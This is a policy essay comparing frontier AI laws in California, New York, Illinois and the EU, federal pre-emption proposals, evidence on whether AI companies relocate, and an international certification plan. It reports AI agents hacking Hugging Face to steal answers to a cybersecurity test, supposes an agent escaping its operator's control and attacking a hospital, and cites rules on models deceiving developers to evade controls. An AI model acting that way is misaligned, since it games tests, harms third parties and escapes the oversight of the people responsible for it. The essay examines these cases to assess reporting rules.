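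The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's main definitions almost word for word, including the computing threshold and the list of incidents that developers must report. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what lawmakers had first approved. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California allows 15 days. New York also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must pay the office's costs and file a statement naming their main owners before they may operate a frontier model in the state.

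New York copied its definitions from California. Industry pressure probably helps explain why Hochul wanted a milder bill, although she gave a different reason. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair complaint about a term like "unreasonable risk", but lawmakers could have defined the term more precisely, and lowering the fines did not make it clearer. Bargaining explains why the stricter parts survived, since Hochul had reportedly been ready to adopt California's text in full.

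Smuha expected companies that already meet one government's rules to lobby for the same rules elsewhere. Something similar seems to have happened in New York, except that the lobbying made the state's law milder than its legislature wanted. Still, New York went from no frontier AI law to one slightly stricter than California's. None of these accounts suggests that Hochul was trying to lure laboratories away from San Francisco, so this was not a race to the bottom.

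A laboratory would have gained little by moving anyway. New York's act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer in Texas with customers in Manhattan must comply. The absence of a downward race therefore suggests that rules tied to sales hold up well under competition between states, but it is weaker evidence about rules that a company could escape by moving its staff or computers.

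Illinois has since passed its own law, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. California left out this requirement. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, traces the Illinois law to those of California and New York.

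### One incident, three reports

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an AI agent working for a business customer escapes its operator's control. It breaks into the network of a hospital in Rotterdam and locks doctors out of their records, and a patient dies. The developer, a large American company, sells the model in California, New York and the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice. It learns of its model's role at noon that day, and the hospital recovers its systems in the evening.

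Both state laws cover a loss of control that causes a death, and neither requires the death to occur in the state. New York must have its report by noon on Thursday 4 March. The EU's AI Office must have one by Saturday 6 March, because the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's deadline is 16 March.

The terms below come from SB 53 as signed, the RAISE Act (including the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), and the European AI Office's code (2025).

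| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm on a catastrophic scale; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations |
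| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None under the code itself; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

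If the attack were still endangering patients, both states would also require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California and New York each require an incident report to give only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The EU's first report must also cover the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolving it.

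A sensible developer would write the European report by Thursday and send shortened versions to New York and California the same day. All three reports would then be filed by New York's deadline, and California's extra twelve days would hardly matter. The fines would also make little difference to a choice between the two states, though the EU's could matter because they rise with turnover.

If the hospital instead noticed the attack in time and nobody was hurt, the EU would still get a report of a serious breach, but California and New York probably would not.

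In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. But OpenAI had reportedly notified the EU.

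LawAI, a research institute, compared the hack with the four kinds of incident in SB 53. It found that three did not apply and that the fourth, which concerns deceptive models, was doubtful. New York copied all four, so its law probably would not have covered the hack either. The EU code is broader but less definite. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered, and two developers could reasonably disagree about which breaches are serious.

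Wiener has since said Newsom should have kept the original bill, and he is probably right on this point. SB 1047's reporting duty covered cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had died.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Vance's suspicion that big companies ask for rules to hold back smaller ones could apply here, though SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

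In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hacks. He accused it of stonewalling state investigations and endangering state and private computer systems, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state could thus act without a report under SB 53, but a lawsuit four months later is a slow and expensive way to get information that officials could have received within days under a reporting duty.

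### Paperwork and conduct

Most of the differences between California and New York create only paperwork. A developer needs two contacts and two forms, and has to keep track of deadlines. New York also requires developers to renew their ownership statement at least every two years and charges large developers a share of its office's costs. The penalty for missing the filing is $1,000 a day, which a frontier developer would barely notice. The fragmentation is mild because nothing in the two acts or the EU code's incident rules forbids what another of them requires.

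A few differences would make a company behave differently:

- Illinois requires developers to let independent auditors examine their safety practices every year.
- California requires large developers to give staff who manage serious risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing. New York's act has no whistleblower section.
- The EU code's recommended structure has a senior executive monitor risk without also running research or product development.

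Like safety tests, all three are hard to confine to one market. Illinois has fewer than 13 million people, yet its audits could change how a Californian laboratory works for everyone. That is good for people elsewhere if the audits are useful, but companies, and states whose voters had no say, can fairly object.

The provisions that lawmakers dropped would have caused much greater fragmentation. If New York had kept its ban on unreasonably risky releases, a developer might have had to withhold a model from New York while selling it in New Jersey. Moving closer to California's rules reduced both fragmentation and safety requirements, so it can be hard to tell whether companies object to rules because they differ between states or because they are strict.

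### Should Washington override the states?

Companies' complaint that they cannot work under a patchwork of fifty state laws is weak so far for frontier AI, because two of the main laws share their definitions and the third builds on them. The complaint is more convincing for rules on hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes, which many more states have written in their own ways. Companies can also reasonably worry that many more frontier laws will follow, even if they can manage the first three.

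Their preferred remedy is pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to the IAPP, the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

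An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law is invalid, and a threat to withhold money works only if the state wants the money more than the law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) observed that New York and California were setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any. Illinois acted seven months after the order. The order may have encouraged New York to stay close to California, because near-identical laws are harder to attack as a patchwork, but it did not stop states from legislating.

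Congress has considered several ways to settle the matter. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page House draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected to the freeze, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

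In September, Senate negotiators drafted a stronger bill that would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A month later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). By December, however, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

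| Proposal | What it would do about frontier AI | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks; audit leading developers twice a year | Bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at AI development |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Impose a duty of care on AI companies; let the government block unsafe models | Override state AI laws |
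| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Override some of them; Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revised bill | Create a regulator that can evaluate and block models, without binding federal safety standards | Leave stronger state laws in force |
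| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Create a regulator that must approve advanced models before release | Leave stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Place government evaluators inside AI companies; make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others | Leave stronger state laws in force |

None of these was law by early December 2026. The June draft would probably have suspended most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both are aimed at frontier model developers. Trahan's position seems to have moved a good deal, from a three-year freeze in June to leaving stronger state laws in place in December.

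Defenders of state laws answer that states can experiment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. California's law is meant to produce evidence while the right rules are still uncertain, and federal lawmakers can learn from it. In under a year, the law has already shown that a reporting rule triggered only by deaths will miss an attack by hundreds of agents. A single federal rule with the same threshold would have missed such an attack in every state, which is the danger Smuha saw in common rules.

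The argument about state experiments is weaker here, because New York adopted California's list of incidents before any real incident had tested it. Since both states use the same definition, they will learn little from comparing results. Illinois's audits are a better example of an experiment, because lawmakers elsewhere can see what auditors find and what the audits cost.

Duplicate reporting is also a poor reason for pre-emption, because the state laws already contain a remedy. California may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if that rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York may do the same, provided it receives a copy of each report. Congress could therefore spare developers duplicate reports by passing a rule that meets this standard, without overriding state law. The states could also accept reports made under each other's laws or the EU's code, a simple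 form of mutual recognition that neither act currently allows.

California's own position is not entirely consistent. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, presumably because lawmakers saw no sense in San Francisco and Oakland each having its own. The same reasoning would support one national law if Congress passed one as strict as the best state law, but not a freeze on state laws in exchange for weaker rules or rules that Congress has yet to write.

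### From states to countries

Some of this experience should apply to countries. A government that legislates second will often copy the first one's definitions, which saves companies work but also spreads any mistakes. Where rules differ only in deadlines, companies are likely to work to the shortest. Lawmakers can also cooperate without a treaty. In September 2026 Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech jointly called on leading AI companies to agree an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Members of parliaments in London, Ottawa and Seoul could make a similar joint appeal.

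Other parts of the states' experience will not transfer to countries. States share a currency, a constitution and federal courts, which can strike down a state law that shuts out other states' products merely to protect local business. States can still set standards for what people sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, which applies wherever the pigs were raised. Countries have trade agreements, but no court with comparable power over all of them.

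Congress can also end the contest between states if it can agree on a law. This gives each state a reason to avoid rules unusual enough to invite a federal override. South Korea and Britain have no legislature above them, so they must resolve their differences through negotiation or accept them.

California also has an advantage because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, within easy reach of its attorney general. A government that regulates foreign developers has to worry that they will withhold a model or that Washington will restrict its export, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. US states don't have to worry about export restrictions. The fear of falling behind China, which makes national governments reluctant to slow their developers down, also affects governors much less, because states have no armies competing for an advantage in AI.

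## Do AI companies move when rules tighten?

Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that AI developers would leave the state, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said something similar about Europe. The race to the bottom in the two-country example depends on such warnings being true, because a lax government gains no business if nobody moves.

A company that talks of leaving could mean several different things, and most of them would not free it from the rule it dislikes.

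| Response | What the country loses | Does the company escape a rule on products sold there? | Does it escape a rule on laboratories there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the headquarters | A legal registration, perhaps some executives | No | No, if the laboratories stay |
| Move research or training | Engineers, computing work, tax revenue | No | Yes |
| Withhold a product | The product, though jobs can stay | Yes | No |
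| Lobby and threaten to leave | Nothing yet | Only if lawmakers give way | Only if lawmakers give way |
| Comply | Nothing | No | No |

Because the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act follow the customer, a developer can escape them only by giving up sales.

### When leaving pays

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game in which a government and a company take turns. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company chooses between complying with the rule and evading it. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, perhaps by applying its law to any product that affects its residents. The company can then withdraw from the market. The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies complying while others evade, or with withdrawal.

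Suppose a chatbot company earns 100 a year in some country. Complying with the rules costs 30, which leaves it with 70. Evading them costs 10, plus a fine of 50 if the government pursues the company, which leaves it with either 90 or 40. The company does better by evading if it thinks the chance of enforcement is below 40%, and by complying if it thinks the chance is higher. Leaving the country would earn it nothing, so a threat to leave would be a bluff.

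Now suppose the rule affects only one new feature, which would earn 20 in that country and cost 30 to adapt. If the company expects the government to enforce the rule, it should withhold the feature. Companies should therefore withhold features fairly readily but very rarely leave a whole market. Lancieri and colleagues' example of a full withdrawal is Google leaving China over censorship rules, which were unusually demanding.

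Regulatory arbitrage works when moving the regulated activity costs a company less than complying, and the government cannot or will not enforce the rule after the move. A company can easily escape a rule on training models within a country's borders by training them elsewhere. Rules on sales are much harder to escape, unless officials lack the technical skill to spot evasion or the political will to punish it.

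### OpenAI in Brussels and Rome

On 24 May 2023, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", as DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) recounts. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

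OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice. This doesn't quite prove Altman was bluffing, because he was objecting to a draft that lawmakers kept changing for months. But the final Act still gave OpenAI binding duties for its models, and the company accepted them.

In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI did temporarily withdraw ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against ChatGPT's use of Italians' personal data. OpenAI suspended access in Italy and began talking to the Garante, according to PPC Land. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was back by 28 April, two days before the deadline for most of the changes.

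OpenAI had agreed to tell people more about how it used their data and to give them more rights over it. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) adds that the company made some of the new information available outside Europe too. So a regulator in one middle-sized country got changes within a month, and some of them reached beyond Europe. The changes were cheap to make, however, and a demand to retrain the model might have ended differently.

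The Garante had much less success when it tried to punish OpenAI. It fined the company €15 million in November 2024. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judges ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm.

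OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national data protection authority could act against it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of that country. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and the court held that Italy had then lost its jurisdiction, according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. The only corporate move in this case was therefore into the EU, and it changed which regulator was in charge. OpenAI may have chosen Dublin for ordinary business reasons, as many American technology companies have, but the effect was the same as regulatory arbitrage.

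Such a move would not change the supervisor of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, though it could for hiring or credit software.

### Apple, Meta and California

The best evidence that strict rules can disadvantage a country is that companies withhold features there. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta have delayed AI products in Europe or not released them there, citing legal uncertainty.

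In June 2024 Apple said it would not release its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their US launch. Apple had first released them only in English, so many Europeans would have had to wait anyway.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. The main dispute was whether the GDPR let it train on Europeans' posts. That September, Meta published the models' weights under a licence that excluded developers based in the EU. It launched a text-only version of its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025.

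So both companies did what they had said they would, and European users and developers lost something. But both disputes were mainly about laws older than the AI Act, and neither company withdrew its main products from Europe. This roughly fits the invented numbers, since a new feature is worth far less than the whole European business.

Meta kept doing business in Europe after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, and it remained bound by the Act. Refusing carried little risk at first because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on models.

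Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so the predictions about it were never tested. SB 53, the milder law that replaced it, took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco that autumn, and OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law. This counts against the idea that any frontier AI law drives developers out, but a law with shutdown duties and liability for unsafe releases would have been a tougher test.

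Companies do leave California for reasons other than AI regulation. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas because of a state law about gender identity in schools. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

### How many start-ups leave Europe

There are too few frontier developers to produce statistics on relocation, so the figures here are for start-ups. Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026) estimate in *New evidence on startup relocation*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that between 3.3% and 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate abroad. Of those that do, 97% keep some operations at home. The sample contained almost 17,000 start-ups, according to Science|Business, so at the lower rate about 560 relocated and about 17 of those kept no operations at home.

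Two comparisons suggest that EU regulation is not the main reason venture-backed start-ups relocate. Only 0.3% to 0.5% of similar start-ups without venture capital relocate, although the same EU laws apply to them. Rates also vary by member state, from 1.9% in Italy and Spain to 14.9% in Romania. National laws differ too, but it seems more likely that Romanian founders leave because there is less money and a smaller market at home. The first comparison calls for some caution because venture capital firms pick companies with ambitions abroad, and those companies might have moved anyway.

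Founders give similar explanations. For the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), consultants approached 440 companies and obtained 71 usable interviews. Access to markets and funding was the top reason for relocating. The most important immediate trigger was an American investor wanting the company to be legally based in the United States, preferably in Delaware. Some of the American parent companies were little more than shells. Every company interviewed had moved only partially and kept its technical work and research in the EU.

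Founders complained in interviews about having to deal with different rules in each member state, and many people in the industry saw the AI Act as a barrier to experiments. These complaints deserve some weight, but the interviewers spoke to companies that had relocated or that Europeans had founded abroad, without a comparison group of companies that faced the same rules and stayed. The bank also warns that its sample is not representative.

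Surveys and anecdotes give much higher figures. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of respondents had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. Including those who were only considering a move probably explains most of the gap between 24% and about 4%. A commentator in Encompass counted 74 AI companies that had left Europe because of the AI Act, and an acquaintance who asked around his own network then counted 136. The commentator says these companies moved everything, which would be surprising because complete moves are rare in Domnick and colleagues' data and little of the Act applied at the time. Nobody can check these claims without a list of the companies.

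Few companies relocate, but those that do include many of the most successful. Nearly 30% of European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. The AI Act cannot have caused those moves, because the Commission only proposed it in April 2021. But if the Act pushed out even one company capable of building frontier models, a low relocation rate would understate the loss to Europe.

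### Money moves more easily than companies

The most careful research on European digital regulation and investment concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses venture deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare data-heavy industries with others, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. The comparison removes changes that affected all European industries equally and changes that affected data-heavy industries everywhere.

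Research on privacy regulation found that the number of funding rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2%, in relative terms, in Europe's data-heavy industries. An earlier version, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), covered 97,717 deals. It found that American investors led 21% fewer EU deals each month, relative to American deals, and invested 13% less. The loss came to about $1.6 billion a year, perhaps a twentieth of EU venture investment, which averaged about 0.2% of GDP, or roughly $30 billion a year.

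The fall in American deals most hurt new companies raising money for the first time. But it eased over time, and the researchers found no significant fall in deals by EU investors. More Americans also began investing as junior partners to Europeans, who presumably understood the new law better. Strict rules seem to have changed who led the deals more than they drove companies out.

The AI Act could have a larger or smaller effect than the GDPR, which applies to almost any company that handles personal data. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a limited set of uses and on the most powerful models.

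Investors' first reaction to the AI Act suggests that companies familiar with the EU's rules have a reason to stay. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF paper, examines share prices around the Commission's proposal of the Act in April 2021. Companies that had a deep presence in the EU and were hiring quickly in AI earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies working on high-risk AI and for those with earlier experience of compliance. Investors apparently expected companies that knew the EU's rules to gain an advantage over those that did not, which may hurt newcomers. The proposal predated ChatGPT and the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so the reaction is weak evidence about frontier developers.

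*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) finds that applications for core AI patents grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States in 2021 compared with the previous five years. The paper presents this as evidence against the claim that regulation suppresses innovation, but the evidence is very weak because the EU AI Act was only proposed in 2021 and placed no duties on companies until 2025. A stricter test in the paper compared the EU with an artificial counterpart built from other countries' data and found no statistically significant difference.

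Annual investment totals are no better as a test, because a few huge deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) attributes about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide to such deals. If a company like Mistral raised a large funding round one year and none the next, the AI Act could look harmless and then disastrous. No study has yet isolated the Act's effect on where companies locate. The available evidence suggests that a mass departure is unlikely, but a modest effect could easily go undetected.

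### Capital, people, electricity and chips

Regulation is one of several influences on where AI companies put their money and staff. Access to capital is probably the strongest for young companies. AI companies received nearly half of the world's venture capital in the first half of 2025 but only 27% of Europe's, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). A founder who needs a very large sum quickly will go to the investors who have it and accept their conditions about where to register the company.

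Tomić and Dragičević used data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to estimate how much regulation and other factors explain why the United States spends more of its GDP on research and development than the EU does. Divided capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. Regulation accounted for 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The study measured regulation with a general index of product market rules, not of AI or privacy law. The result supports the view that Europe's problems are mostly about money and industry, but it can't show that the AI Act is harmless.

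Skilled workers can draw companies to Europe or away from it. The companies the European Investment Bank studied kept their engineers in Europe because they were good and cost less than Americans. Tomić and Dragičević argue that AI talent flows from the United States to the EU. For 2022, they count about 98 AI patents with American inventors and European applicants, and about 77 with European inventors and American applicants. But they classify inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who has moved to San Francisco to work for an American company counts as an American inventor. Their method therefore misses the kind of brain drain that worries European politicians.

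Electricity and chips matter more for training large models than where a company has its head office. OpenAI is based in San Francisco but uses a huge data centre in Abilene, Texas, where land and power are easier to get. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A country that abolished all its AI rules would still need enough electricity, and American export controls could still stop it from getting the best chips.

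These influences weaken the effect of regulation on where companies locate, but do not eliminate it. A company choosing between two places with similar power, people and capital might well choose based on the rules. Texas and Arizona fit that description better than France and the United States do.

### Shopping for a sandbox

Competition could also occur inside the EU, even though its members share one AI law. The AI Act requires each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox for AI systems that are not yet on sale. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies pick whichever national sandbox seems easiest. Governments have a reason to encourage this, since a popular sandbox may attract AI businesses to the country.

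Ahern also explains why sandboxes may offer companies too little to make shopping around for one worth much effort. Sandboxes under the AI Act generally do not relax the rules, unlike some financial technology sandboxes. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but people it harms can still sue. At the end, the company gets a report that assessors must look on favourably, but the report does not certify that the system complies. Companies may also dislike showing a regulator their secrets and weaknesses.

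Spain was early to open a sandbox. It received 44 applications and accepted 12 projects, and testing began in April 2025. The applications show some demand for official help, but they don't show that companies are shopping between countries, which would require them to turn down one country's sandbox for a softer one.

The Commission can issue guidelines to ensure that all member states recognise participation in any national sandbox equally. This would save companies from repeating the process, but it could also encourage them to shop for the most lenient country, because its report would then count everywhere. Ahern proposes closer coordination between national authorities to address this. Common minimum standards for the reports would help most and should probably come before mutual recognition.

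### How threats change laws

Threats to leave can do harm even when few companies relocate, because companies don't need to move if lawmakers give way. Lancieri and colleagues distinguish between arbitrage and capture. A company that practises arbitrage changes which law applies to it, while a company that captures a regulator gets the law, or its enforcement, changed to suit its own interests at the public's expense. The possibility of arbitrage can help companies capture regulators, because they can play one government off against another. Lancieri and colleagues think Mistral has partly managed this in the EU, and they accuse technology companies of having captured Ireland's privacy regulator.

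OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is the best-documented case of a company getting AI rules changed without relocating. Perrigo (2023) obtained the European Commission's records of its contacts with the company for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions.

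The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

But Altman's threat is very unlikely to have caused these changes. OpenAI had asked for them eight months before the threat, and members of the Parliament had already agreed on most of their text earlier that May. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. Some of the requests were reasonable, since a tool that drafts a job advertisement is much less dangerous than one that rejects applicants. Lawmakers who accepted those requests because the arguments were good were not captured, even if the companies profited.

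Elsewhere, the evidence that threats changed laws is suggestive at best. Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, as British ministers did for delaying their AI bill. Fear that companies would leave probably contributed to both decisions. Ministers rarely put this worry in writing, and it can stop a bill before any company makes a threat.

Governments could test such threats better than they do. Several kinds of evidence would help them tell a credible one from a bluff:

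- **The sums.** A company that says it can't afford to comply should be able to show that compliance would cost more than it earns in the market.
- **The escape.** Moving a headquarters makes little sense as a response to a rule that follows the product.
- **Preparations.** A company that means to go will sign leases, move staff or build the software to block users in the country.
- **Statements to investors.** A listed company can face lawsuits for misleading its shareholders about a serious risk, so a threat that appears only in meetings with politicians deserves less belief.
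- **Conduct elsewhere.** A company that already meets a similar rule in another country can probably meet this one.

Altman's 2023 warning does badly on this list. Europe was one of the largest markets OpenAI could hope for, and leaving would have freed it from the Act only if it also gave up its European customers. Apple's and Meta's warnings about particular features do much better, since holding back a feature meant giving up little and both companies later did so.

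The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules until December 2027 could provide a more systematic test than a commentator's tally. If those rules drive start-ups away, fewer makers of hiring and credit software should leave during the delay, and more should leave as the new date approaches, relative to start-ups that the rules never covered. Some founders will plan further ahead, which would make the effect harder to detect. Researchers could start recording now which start-ups leave and when.

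## A proposal to tie market access to safety certification

Few AI companies will give up a large market to avoid a rule, so strict governments can use access to their markets to pressure laxer ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for doing this jointly. Robert Trager is a political scientist at Oxford, and two of his eleven co-authors worked at Microsoft. Trager and his co-authors published the plan shortly before the Bletchley summit. They hoped that a global summit would start work on a new organisation, with its structure settled within six months, but no summit has started that work.

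### How certification would work

The plan has four steps:

1. A group of governments founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum safety standards for the most capable civilian models.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The IAIO checks both the law and the regulator. If they are good enough, it certifies the country. It does not certify companies or models.
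4. Certified countries refuse AI products, and goods made with AI, from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system as one possible standard. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. This threshold would now cover many models that nobody considers frontier AI, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it. Companies training large models would themselves need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

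The plan would certify countries mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside a leading laboratory could learn how it trains its models and tell a rival. Instead, American officials would inspect American laboratories, and the IAIO would judge only whether those officials were doing their job.

In the two-country example, a lax government with a strict neighbour gets a payoff of 9 if markets are open but only 4 if the neighbour bars its products. Strict rules would give it 8. A strict government can bar products without an IAIO, but it then has to judge every other country's regulator itself, and exporters can dismiss its verdicts as protectionism.

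Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually hope that somebody else will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this version a government that failed to impose the bans would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that such an agreement would be harder to launch and might collapse if one large market left.

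### Aircraft, banks and ships

The plan borrows from three existing systems, none of which gives the international body the power to punish anyone.

| System | What it judges | What a bad result can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A country's oversight of its airlines | Large markets keep the country's airlines out |
| Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A country's laws and how well it enforces them | Foreign banks delay or refuse its payments |
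| Shipping: the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and national port inspectors | A country's oversight of ships under its flag, and the ships themselves | Ports detain ships or turn them away |

In aviation, the pressure comes mostly from national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can restrict their airlines' flights to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding US routes. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

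Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to found ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The audits can explain only part of this decline, because the FAA began its foreign assessments in 1992 and ICAO its regular audits in 1999, after jet engines, radar and better training had already made flying much safer.

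The worst failure involved the FAA, which let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its 737 MAX. Most foreign regulators relied on the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of a country's whole oversight system can easily miss a bad decision about one product, and the IAIO would face the same risk if a national regulator were too close to its country's AI companies.

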